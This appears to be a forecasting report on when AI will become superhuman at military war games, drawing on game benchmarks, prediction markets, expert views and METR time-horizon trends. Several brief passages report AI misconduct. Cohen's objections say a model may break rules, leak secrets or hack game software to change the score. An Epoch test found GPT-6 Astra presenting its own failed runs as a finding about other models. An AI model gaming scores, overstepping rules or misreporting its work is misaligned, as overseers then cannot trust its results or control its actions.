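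Language models play a growing number of other strategy games, but mostly against one another. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, which began with chess. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that it was adding poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing and persuasion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking at the time, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) ran more than 40,000 matches between twelve models in 50 betting games with hidden information. The games were new and computer-generated, so no model could have read about them in training. War-game organisers could generate new scenarios in the same way to keep them secret.

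In *LLM Skirmish*, models write programs that choose the moves in a real-time strategy game, and the programs play against each other. Claude Opus 4.5's programs won 85 of their 100 games against other models' programs. This method could suit professional simulations because a finished program can give orders to hundreds of units without waiting for a language model to process each one. The ability to write such programs also makes language models more useful to researchers who build trained agents, since much of that work is writing code.

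None of these rankings can show how a model compares with a strong human player, because a model could beat every other model and still lose to a decent club player.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) compares language models with an experienced human player at *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The game is not a war game and has no human opponent, but it requires planning and learning many unfamiliar rules. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the rulebook and could take notes between attempts. In up to 30 attempts, they showed almost no sign of improving, and all stayed far below the human player's score of 20 out of 21.

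The models' main mistake was tactical. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to damage, which allowed about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. Random moves would have lost 3.5. The models often pursued their objectives without first dealing with the threats around them, which would be a harmful habit in a war game. They also experimented too little, often keeping similar decks when they could have used most of their attempts to look for a better one.

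This is some evidence, though limited, against a language model soon passing the unseen-scenario test without special training. Epoch AI's human score came from one very experienced player. Epoch AI guesses that most beginners would score between 0 and 8 on their first attempt, so the models did less badly than this comparison suggests. A strategy guide written by an experienced player raised the models' scores by 2 to 3.5 points, and a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI also thinks that training aimed at the game could improve results. A contractor preparing a model for *Command: Professional Edition* could provide both the guide and the training.

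Some models, including those Epoch AI tested in July 2026, are newer than any named in these studies. Published results for the newest models in war games, or in similar strategy games against people, are hard to find. They are probably better players, but how much better is uncertain. Epoch AI found that scores in *Earthborne Rangers* had risen only modestly over the previous year, while models were improving quickly at many other tasks. A fairly inexpensive direct test would be a hundred rounds of something like the Baltic card game against people who had practised it, which would be better evidence of a model's skill than any of the nuclear crises.

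## What experts and forecasters have predicted, and how similar predictions fared

No one seems to have publicly forecast when AI will play military war games at superhuman level. Forecasting sites have run questions on board games, computer games and AI that outperforms people at everything, but apparently not on professional simulations or seminar games. War gamers are interested in AI, and Wargaming Weekly's newsletter series *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (2026) reached its sixteenth part in October 2026. But war gamers mostly argue about whether and how to use AI, and rarely give dates.

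A forecaster therefore has to borrow from neighbouring questions, all of which ask something a little different.

### Diplomacy, and a date that keeps moving

The forecasting question closest to this report's is probably *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022), about Diplomacy, the board game that Cicero played. It appeared on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' estimates, in this case from about 100 people. Diplomacy has no adjudicator who improvises, but its players negotiate, deceive one another and move in secret, as in many strategic war games.

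The estimate has changed a lot:

| When forecasters gave it | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | November 20, 2025 | December 2024 to April 2027 | 11 months |
| August 2025 | November 26, 2026 | September 2025 to September 2028 | 15 months |
| November 2025 | July 11, 2027 | May 2026 to July 2029 | 20 months |

Some of this slippage is automatic. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, each month without it pushes the median back by a month, and the wait stays the same. But here the median wait grew from 11 months to 20, which implies that the monthly chance fell from about 6 percent to about 3.4 percent. So Metaculus forecasters came to expect slower progress, even though AI was improving quickly at most things that year. They also raised the chance that it would take until after the start of 2040, from 0.9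 percent in December 2024 to 5 percent by August 2025.

The median forecast date, November 2026, has passed without a clearly superhuman Diplomacy agent. One missed date is weak evidence, but forecasts for this game have so far been too early, if anything.

One reason for the delay is that Cicero's result left the question open. *On the Diplomacy AI* points out that Cicero's games had five-minute turns, which give people very little time to think but hardly affect a program. It predicts that AI would do worse against people who had longer to negotiate. In one recorded game, a human player got out of serious trouble partly by learning and exploiting the programs' habits. Settling the question would take a long match with longer turns against the best players, and it isn't clear that anyone plans to hold one.

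The question is about when a superhuman agent will be "revealed", which could be years after it becomes superhuman if nobody arranges a convincing match sooner. War games have the same problem, and an armed force with a superhuman agent might prefer to keep it secret.

### Computer games with a lower bar

Manifold's question *When will LLMs be better at Paradox grand strategy games* sounds even closer to war gaming. Paradox makes computer games that put the player in charge of a country, including *Hearts of Iron*, which covers the Second World War. Manifold is a prediction market, where people bet play money on an outcome and the prices give its probability. In February 2026, the market's expected date was June 2029.

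However, the language model only has to play better than the program that controls the game's other countries. The person who wrote the question says that people reach this level within tens of hours, and that a player well below the human median could be good enough. The model also has to work from the screen and sound, as a person does, so much of the difficulty may lie in reading menus. An agent connected directly to a military simulation would avoid that. The question would also resolve, without any test of skill, if Paradox built a language model into one of its games.

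Only six people had traded in this market. It still showed a 3 percent chance for 2025 after that year had ended, which suggests that nobody was paying it much attention. The date therefore deserves almost no weight in a forecast.

Two other markets, which appeared in April 2026 alongside Manifold's *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*, set a higher bar. One put the chance that AI would beat top players at *Civilization VI*, an empire-building game, without cheating by the end of 2026 at 18 percent. The other put the chance that an AI in 2028 could play randomly selected computer games at human level without practice at 47 percent. Being able to play unfamiliar games without practice would help an agent in the unseen-scenario test, but that test requires play well above human level.

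All of these dates depend on how much effort goes into a game as well as how difficult it is. In November 2025 the Metaculus median for AI beating top players at Poohsticks was January 2033, more than five years after the median for Diplomacy. In Poohsticks, players drop sticks off one side of a bridge and see whose comes out first on the other. An AI would need a robot to play it, and few laboratories are likely to build one for the purpose, even though the game is no deeper than Diplomacy.

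### An upper limit from forecasts of AI in general

Sentinel, a forecasting group, asked its members in 2026 when there will be an AI system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". It first published a combined median of 2039, then corrected this to 2031, which is the middle of the five forecasters' own medians (2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050). Sentinel also gave a range of 2028 to 2050, although none of the five medians is earlier than 2030.

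This forecast limits how late the war-game date can be. Playing war games is a cognitive task, so an AI that is much better than the best human at every such task must be superhuman at war games too. Let W(t) be the probability that AI is superhuman at war games by time t, and A(t) the probability that it is superhuman at everything. Then

W(t) ≥ A(t)

and the median for war games can't be later than the median for everything. Anyone who expects all-round superhuman AI in 2031 and superhuman war gaming in 2040 is contradicting themselves.

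The limit is loose, partly because Sentinel's forecasters assumed that there would be no catastrophe and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. If a forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that both assumptions hold, the limit implies at least a 35 percent chance (0.7 × 0.5) of superhuman war gaming by 2031, and the median could be later. All three tests also require a demonstration, which might come after an AI has the ability. In a big game, the AI would have to beat a team, which is harder than beating the best individual, although an AI that good could probably run many copies of itself.

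Five people is also a small sample. If one of those who said 2030 had said 2040 instead, the combined median would have moved from 2031 to 2038. The five people's ranges differed widely, with the earliest 10th percentile at October 2027 and the latest 90th percentile at "never".

A forecaster can use Sentinel's estimate to rule out very late medians, but not to tell how early to expect superhuman play. AI became superhuman at chess decades ago and still can't outdo people at everything, so it could become superhuman at war games long before 2031.

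### What people who know war games think

Specialists have mostly debated what AI players will be useful for. In their 2025 review, Matlin and colleagues said that language models were approaching the level of human experts at strategic planning and would one day surpass it. That prediction is hard to score because it has no date. Despite expecting models to surpass experts, Matlin now argues that no war game using language models should inform military planning without an auditable safety case.

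Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a war-game practitioner, says that AI can play a "decent (not perfect)" enemy side, and that most of what AI now does routinely in war gaming was only being demonstrated about a year earlier. This is one person's impression, and decent play is far below superhuman level. But organisers can now run a scenario thousands of times before people play it. They do this to see the range of outcomes, but the same ability is part of what is needed to train an agent.

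The US Marine Corps' stated aim of bringing "Super Intelligence" into war gaming is a goal rather than a prediction. Having a customer makes a serious attempt more likely, but armed forces also announce many technologies that arrive late or not at all. The label covers any AI, so forecasters can't infer from it what level of play the Marines expect.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, has given the fullest account of why AI might be better at command. Most of his evidence in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* comes from games. AlphaZero has the same chess pieces and sees the same board as its opponent, but grandmasters say it coordinates attacks across the whole board better than people do. Human players of StarCraft and Dota 2 felt under constant pressure from AI opponents. Poker programs vary the size of their bets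 wildly, which even unemotional professionals find hard to handle.

Some of this carries over less well to war games. AlphaStar's grasp of the big picture came partly from its disputed view of the whole map, and constant pressure matters little when each turn lasts a day. Scharre's stronger argument, made to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that runs a podcast on global problems, is about scale. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no one can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Scharre compares this to team sports, which usually have between five and a dozen or so players on the field. With 100 players a side and 50 balls, people would have to organise football completely differently, while robots might coordinate perfectly well. In a large war game, the human side divides the work among many people, who must keep one another informed. A single agent might avoid that work, and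 its advantage would grow with the number of units. The trained agents described so far haven't shown this advantage in professional simulations, but the argument is a good reason to think that the human lead won't last once agents can train on such games at all.

Scharre suggests in one interview that it might take 15 to 30 years for armed forces to fight at a speed that people can't follow, and in the other that it might take "several decades". Scharre thinks the slowest part is learning how to use new technology, which can take much longer than acquiring it. These are not forecasts of superhuman play in war games, which should come earlier because an agent can win a war game before anyone entrusts real soldiers to it.

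Scharre also describes what AI may lack in war. Commanders can give people vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and expect them to work out the meaning. Enemies also do things that no test anticipated. Scharre's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew that the system was new and might not work, and he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars detected nothing, so he reported that the alarm was false. Scharre doubts that an automated system could have considered the wider context in this way. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that language models seem to have a good deal of context and can learn to be cautious. That is a fair objection, and Scharre accepts that AI might be able to make such judgments.

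How much these limits matter depends on the test. The fixed-scenario test is a closed game with explicit victory conditions and rules that define what a sensor report can mean, so an agent needs little of the kind of judgment Petrov showed. In an open-ended game, noticing that a briefing makes no sense may be a large part of playing well. Scharre's doubts are therefore a reason to forecast a later date for the open-ended test, but they hardly affect the forecast for the fixed-scenario one.

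### Does Cohen's objection concern winning?

Cohen is the most pessimistic, doubting that language models will ever conduct a matrix game like ISIS Crisis as a professional does. Cohen argues that a model never has a grudge against the organiser or a fondness for another player, has more information than even a well-informed official, and doesn't forget in the way people do. Cohen adds that it may break rules to reach its goal, reveal a secret it was asked to keep, or misunderstand why people play games.

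Most of these are objections to using a model as a stand-in for a person. Forgetting things is realistic, but it loses games, and so does a grudge that leads a player to attack the wrong country. A chess program wins partly because it doesn't imitate a grandmaster's nerves. Cohen says that professionals design war games to study how people decide, and that the result may be the least interesting part. If so, a model could pass the open-ended test even if Cohen is entirely right about the value of AI players.

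Two of the objections are relevant to winning. A model that tells an ally's secrets to an enemy will lose negotiations, and a model that hacks the game software to change the score should be disqualified. Both faults are fixable in principle, and organisers can easily guard against the second in a match by limiting what the agent can access.

Cohen's point about oddness may matter more if it is applied to predicting odd behavior rather than displaying it. To beat odd people by a wide margin, a player has to predict them, and the language models in the MiaoSuan study were poor at predicting reckless opponents. An agent can do without this skill in a two-sided game by playing a balanced strategy. That doesn't work in a game with six governments and a press corps, because the result depends on whom the other players trust, so human oddness is a real obstacle in games with many sides.

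### The record of earlier forecasts

In December 2015, Adrian (2015) asked Metaculus forecasters about Go in *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. The community gave it a 90 percent chance, and it happened. But this was an easy forecast, because the question stayed open until March 1, 2016, and DeepMind had announced in January that AlphaGo had already beaten a professional.

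Diplomacy is a better example of what specialists can miss. Yoram Bachrach worked at DeepMind on a version of the game without negotiation. *Human level full press Diplomacy some bare facts* recounts that he said in February 2021 that the full game would need progress in "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. Cicero was playing the full game well by the end of 2022. Bachrach gave no date, but a forecaster who heard about the missing capability might easily have guessed that it would take ten years. Lists of what AI still lacks for war games, including those in this report, deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

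AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated nearly all the questions from its 2016 and 2022 surveys so that answers could be compared over time. For it, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Together, these researchers gave several AI milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028.

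The dates such surveys report depend partly on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst has to draw a curve through each respondent's points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment. Suppose one respondent is sure that something will happen in 2030 and another is sure it will happen in 2050. Averaging their dates gives 2040, which neither of them predicted. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50 percent chance that it will happen by 2030. The same choice affects the combined forecast of a small group like Sentinel's.

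The worst miss on record may come from a later survey. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set with a million-dollar reward for each. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores this and other forecasts from the previous 18 months:

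| What forecasters estimated | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
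| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would take six months, it usually took six to 18. Todd's own two test-score forecasts in the table were more optimistic than those of most people on the same forecasting panel, but still far too low. Todd had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of the mathematical breakthrough by the end of 2027.

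Todd gives two reasons for predicting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also underestimated what small gains at low scores meant. A score that starts at 2 percent and doubles at regular intervals goes to 4, 8, 16 and then 32 percent. Someone who saw only the first step and expected the same two-point gain each time would predict 10 percent at the end, less than a third of the actual score.

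Win rates in games can mislead people in a similar way. An agent that beats experts in 10 percent of games is about 380 Elo points behind them. With each gain of 190 points, its win rate would rise from 10 percent to 25, 50, 75 and then 90 percent. It would look hopeless at the start but be even with the experts after two gains. The Generals.io agent made a similar jump, from winning about a tenth of its games against the best players in 2025 to well over half in 2026.

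### Forecasts that did better, and some that were too early

Forecasters have done much better over short periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters expected 60 percent on a test of simple computer tasks, and the best AI scored 72.6 percent. Their only large error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Todd's forecast was below 40 percent even though it was for a full year later, which suggests that the choice of forecasters can matter as much as correcting their forecasts.

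Results in games have been less dramatic than in mathematics. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence gave an 80 percent chance that AI would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). AI did so by June. Planned Obsolescence also gave a 20 percent chance that AI would match a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game about fighting monsters. By mid-August AI was nowhere near that level. In one project, agents using software built for the game won six of ten attempts on the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. One success at 80 percent and one failure so far at 20 percent is about what a good forecaster would hope for. *Hurtling through 2026* judged mathematics to be well ahead of the predictions and game play only "a bit ahead".

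Forecasting itself is a more surprising case, because it takes broad judgment about world events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports predictions of when AI would overtake top human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Matching top forecasters is not the same as overtaking them, so none of these predictions has failed yet, but the later dates look too late. AI seems able to do well at tasks that require judgment if performance is scored.

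Other forecasts have been too early. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them afterwards. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025. Since the predictions are of events expected within 12 months, most of the misses are presumably things that happened late or never happened. This record is consistent with Todd's, because people who pick bold events tend to be too early even though people who estimate a number on a chart have recently been too low.

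### How far to move a war-game estimate

*Hurtling through 2026* concluded that, overall, AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. The simplest correction is to divide a specialist's forecast by 1.3 or 1.5, which would shorten a ten-year forecast for superhuman war gaming to about seven to eight years. Correcting by the error on the Millennium problem, where a predicted wait of about 30 years turned out to be less than two, would shorten it to about seven months. That is implausibly short, because training on a professional simulation and organising the matches could take longer.

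Even the smaller correction could be too big. Anyone making a forecast in December 2026 already knows how 2025 and 2026 turned out and has probably moved their predicted dates earlier. Todd's forecasts, for example, had become more accurate by the end of 2025, after Todd noticed the errors. Correcting a forecast that has already been adjusted counts the same evidence twice. There is also no reason to correct the 18-year median from earlier games, because it comes from the dates when AI mastered those games rather than from forecasts that could have been too pessimistic.

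The choice of tasks is another problem. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that its milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Developers can use a test score or a checkable proof to train AI, and companies compete over the results. The fixed-scenario test has these features, so forecasters should apply most of the correction to it. The correction makes sense for the unseen-scenario test only if a capable team keeps working on a professional simulation, as Strategy Robot seems to be doing.

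The forecast for the open-ended test should change much less. ForecastBench shows that AI can catch up quickly at judgment, but its questions eventually have right answers, which an open-ended war game doesn't have. Hardly anyone has made a forecast for such games, so no one can be sure how much too late such forecasts tend to be.

For all three tests, the correction should shift the median more than it narrows the range. The forecast date for Diplomacy moved almost 20 months later in under a year, even as AI advanced quickly in other areas, and StarCraft II still has no clear result. A forecaster who moves the median from ten years to seven or eight should still leave substantial probability beyond 15 years, because nobody with the money and skill may decide that beating the best war gamers is worth the effort.

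## Working out a date: trends, separate probabilities and new evidence

Forecasting when AI will play war games at a superhuman level requires several numbers that nobody has measured. A forecaster has to guess them, and should state each guess separately so that anyone who disagrees can change it and redo the calculation.

### How METR measures progress

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes the best-known trend in what they can do. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has three steps:

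1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. If three people take one, two and four hours, it is a two-hour task.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds where it crosses 50 percent.

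The curve has the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t. A better model has a higher a, and b measures how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At the horizon, p is one half, so the left side is zero and log₂(t) = a ÷ b.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, so a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

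In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Doubling used to take longer, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt's LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

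### Projecting the trend to a 180-hour game

Suppose, as an illustration, that the target is a game of 180 hours, the playing time of Global 21 (nine days of 20 hours). If H is today's horizon in war games, in hours, and D is the doubling time in months, the wait in months is

D × log₂(180 ÷ H)

| Horizon in war games today | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 2.7 | 10 months | September 2027 |
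| 27 hours | 7 months | 2.7 | 19 months | June 2028 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 months | 7.5 | 27 months | February 2029 |
| 1 hour | 7 months | 7.5 | 52 months | April 2031 |

The first two rows assume that models are as good at war games as they are at software, which nobody has shown. The one-hour start is also an illustration, but there is some reason to expect a gap of roughly that size. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Dividing 27 hours by 33 gives 49 minutes. These ratios come from work at technology companies rather than war games, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would exaggerate the gap.

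The seven-month doubling time is close to the long-run rate. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been speeding up progress by scaling reinforcement learning, which can't keep growing as fast once it takes a sizable share of their computing budgets. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November. If it comes a year from now, a model that starts at one hour will reach about 10 hours by then and need another 29 months, for a total of 41.

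Progress could also speed up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to greatly accelerate AI research. If, for illustration, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, the 27-month wait would shrink to about 20 months.

Errors in METR's measurements matter less than these choices. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, or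 a little over one month of progress.

If an extra hour added a different amount of difficulty on longer tasks, that would be harder to notice. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's older tasks and found that those that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer ones to follow the same trend. The stretch from 27 to 180 hours could therefore be unusually easy or unusually hard.

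Extrapolation has worked fairly well over a single year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (median), with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, a very uncertain estimate with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

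### Completing a task and beating an expert

A model with a 180-hour horizon in war games could do half of the tasks that take a skilled person 180 hours, which falls well short of superhuman play. Unlike war games, METR's tasks generally have no opponent. A programmer repairing a database, for example, doesn't face a rival trying to break it again.

Suppose an agent plays a sound game half the time and makes a losing blunder the other half. If its sound games are as good as an expert's, it wins half of those against the expert, or 25 percent of all its games. That puts it 190 Elo points behind the expert. The sample criteria for the fixed-scenario and unseen-scenario tests require a score of 70 percent, and the agent would have to gain about 340 points to reach it.

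In earlier games, the median gap between strong human play and clearly superhuman play was two years, which is a rough guide to how long that takes. Adding 24 months to each row of the table gives waits of 34, 43, 51 and 76 months, or dates from September 2029 to April 2033.

The 180 hours may also be the wrong length, because it measures elapsed time and Global 21 had more than 700 participants. If one side's play took 100 people the whole nine days, for example, the target would be 18,000 hours of work, which would add another 24 months at the current pace. But METR doesn't count work that splits into independent pieces as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A naval campaign splits up to some extent, because the officer refuelling one squadron can ignore most of the submarine hunt, but the decisions on day six still depend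 on what happened on day two.

Length could even be a poor guide to how hard a war game is for AI. A serious chess game takes several hours and a game of Poohsticks a minute or two, yet AI mastered chess decades ago. The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks. However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link for video-understanding tasks, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of paid work.

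### Does progress on checkable tasks carry over?

Most real work lacks the automatic checkers that help developers train models in coding and mathematics. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, a difference that a forecaster would have missed by looking only at Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, where the two roughly tie.

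A score of 65 percent can make a model seem closer to success than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, from an earlier round of the same project, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained that the models may have earned the easy marks, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A war gamer who made the same mistake would blame the enemy for losses caused by a bad fuel plan, and would learn the wrong lesson for the next turn.

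The models in the November test also tended to rely on their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work. Both tendencies would limit an agent that writes hundreds of plans and has to choose one.

METR has seen similar weaknesses. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So judgment is improving, though nobody has estimated a doubling time for it.

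The evidence from games is more favourable. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of their attempts at base difficulty. Good human players find that level easy, so the result is little evidence about superhuman play, but it suggests that progress can carry over quickly to a game with a clear outcome, which the unseen-scenario test also has. For the open-ended test, Epoch AI's findings are the better guide, and they are a reason to give the trend much less weight.

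### The ability, the agent and the public test

Having the ability isn't enough to settle a public forecasting question. Somebody has to build the agent and then test it where other people can see the result. As an illustration, take the unseen-scenario test and suppose that by the end of 2031:

- there is a 0.7 chance that a skilled, well-funded team could build an agent good enough to pass
- if that is possible, there is a 0.8 chance that somebody has done it
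- if somebody has, there is a 0.5 chance that the agent has passed a public test

The chance that the agent exists is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The chance that a public question has resolved Yes is 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28. Two forecasters who agree on all three probabilities could therefore answer 56 percent and 28 percent if they read the question differently.

The forecaster has to estimate the second and third probabilities assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Teams often give up on agents that don't work, so somebody is more likely to build a successful one in a world where it is possible. If a forecaster averaged over all worlds and used 0.6 instead of 0.8, the agent's chance of existing would come out at 0.42, which is too low because it counts the technical difficulty twice. Adding more steps can also make the estimate too low. Six steps with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to 0.26,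 and people who list many steps often forget that there may be a way around some of them. For example, if a general language model becomes good enough at war games without special training, nobody has to build a specialized agent.

The chance that the ability exists depends mainly on the trend and how well it carries over to war games, and for trained agents also on how fast the simulator runs. The chance that somebody builds the agent depends on cost, access and motive. The cost has fallen a lot, as it did for Stratego. For example, if each of three teams has a 20 percent chance of making a serious attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. With seven teams it is 79 percent. These figures assume that the teams decide independently, which they won't if they all need the same company's permission to use its combat software.

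An agent will be tested publicly only if its owner wants it to be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how much can stay hidden even when a company invites outsiders in. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. An armed force has stronger reasons for secrecy than a company. But a contractor looking for customers may want to publicize that its agent beat the champions, and university teams normally publish their results.

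Over a longer period, the forecast can't exceed the third number, the chance of a public test. Suppose it is certain that by 2050 the ability will exist and somebody will have built the agent, but the chance of a public test is still 0.5. The probability for the public question then only just reaches 0.5. If the chance of a public test stays there, any doubt about the other two steps means the forecast never has a median date. A forecaster can reasonably argue that this chance will also rise as costs fall and more teams own such agents, but the median then depends entirely on that further assumption.

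### Learning from a tournament

The results of a tournament like the Mindgame Tournament, where people are due to play Strategy Robot's agent until April 2027, can change a forecast. How much the forecast should change depends on what results the forecaster would have expected if superhuman play were near and if it were far off.

As an illustration, start with a 30 percent chance that an agent is better than the best humans on a platform, in scenarios it may have trained on. Suppose that an agent this good would win the tournament 80 percent of the time. It might still lose through bad luck, a software fault or a weakness that somebody discovers. Suppose also that a lesser agent would win 25 percent of the time. In 1,000 imaginary cases, 300 agents are superhuman and 240 of them win, while 700 are not and 175 of those win. So 240 of the 415 winners are superhuman:

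chance after a win = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.24 ÷ 0.415 = 58%

chance after a loss = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.75) = 0.06 ÷ 0.585 = 10%

In the example, a win roughly doubles the estimate but leaves much doubt, because more than two-fifths of the winners are ordinary agents.

Weak entrants make a win less informative, since a merely decent agent would beat them too. A short match does the same, because luck decides more of it. With the same 30 percent start, and with further illustrative numbers:

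| Event | Chance of a win if superhuman | Chance of a win if not | Estimate after a win | Estimate after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament with strong entrants | 80% | 25% | 58% | 10% |
| Tournament with weak entrants | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| One game against a top player | 70% | 45% | 40% | 19% |

The loss to weak entrants lowers the estimate most, because a superhuman agent should hardly ever lose to them. More games provide much stronger evidence. If the agent wins 14 of 20 independent games against top players, and the probabilities in the last row apply to each game, the estimate rises from 30 to 85 percent.

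There may be no published result. If organisers would publish 90 percent of wins but only 30 percent of losses, because losses are embarrassing, the lack of a result would lower the estimate from 30 to 15 percent, using the strong-entrant numbers. If they would publish 90 percent of losses but only 30 percent of wins, because they don't want enemies to know about a good agent, it would raise the estimate to 50 percent. Anyone who can't tell which publication pattern is more likely should leave the estimate about where it was.

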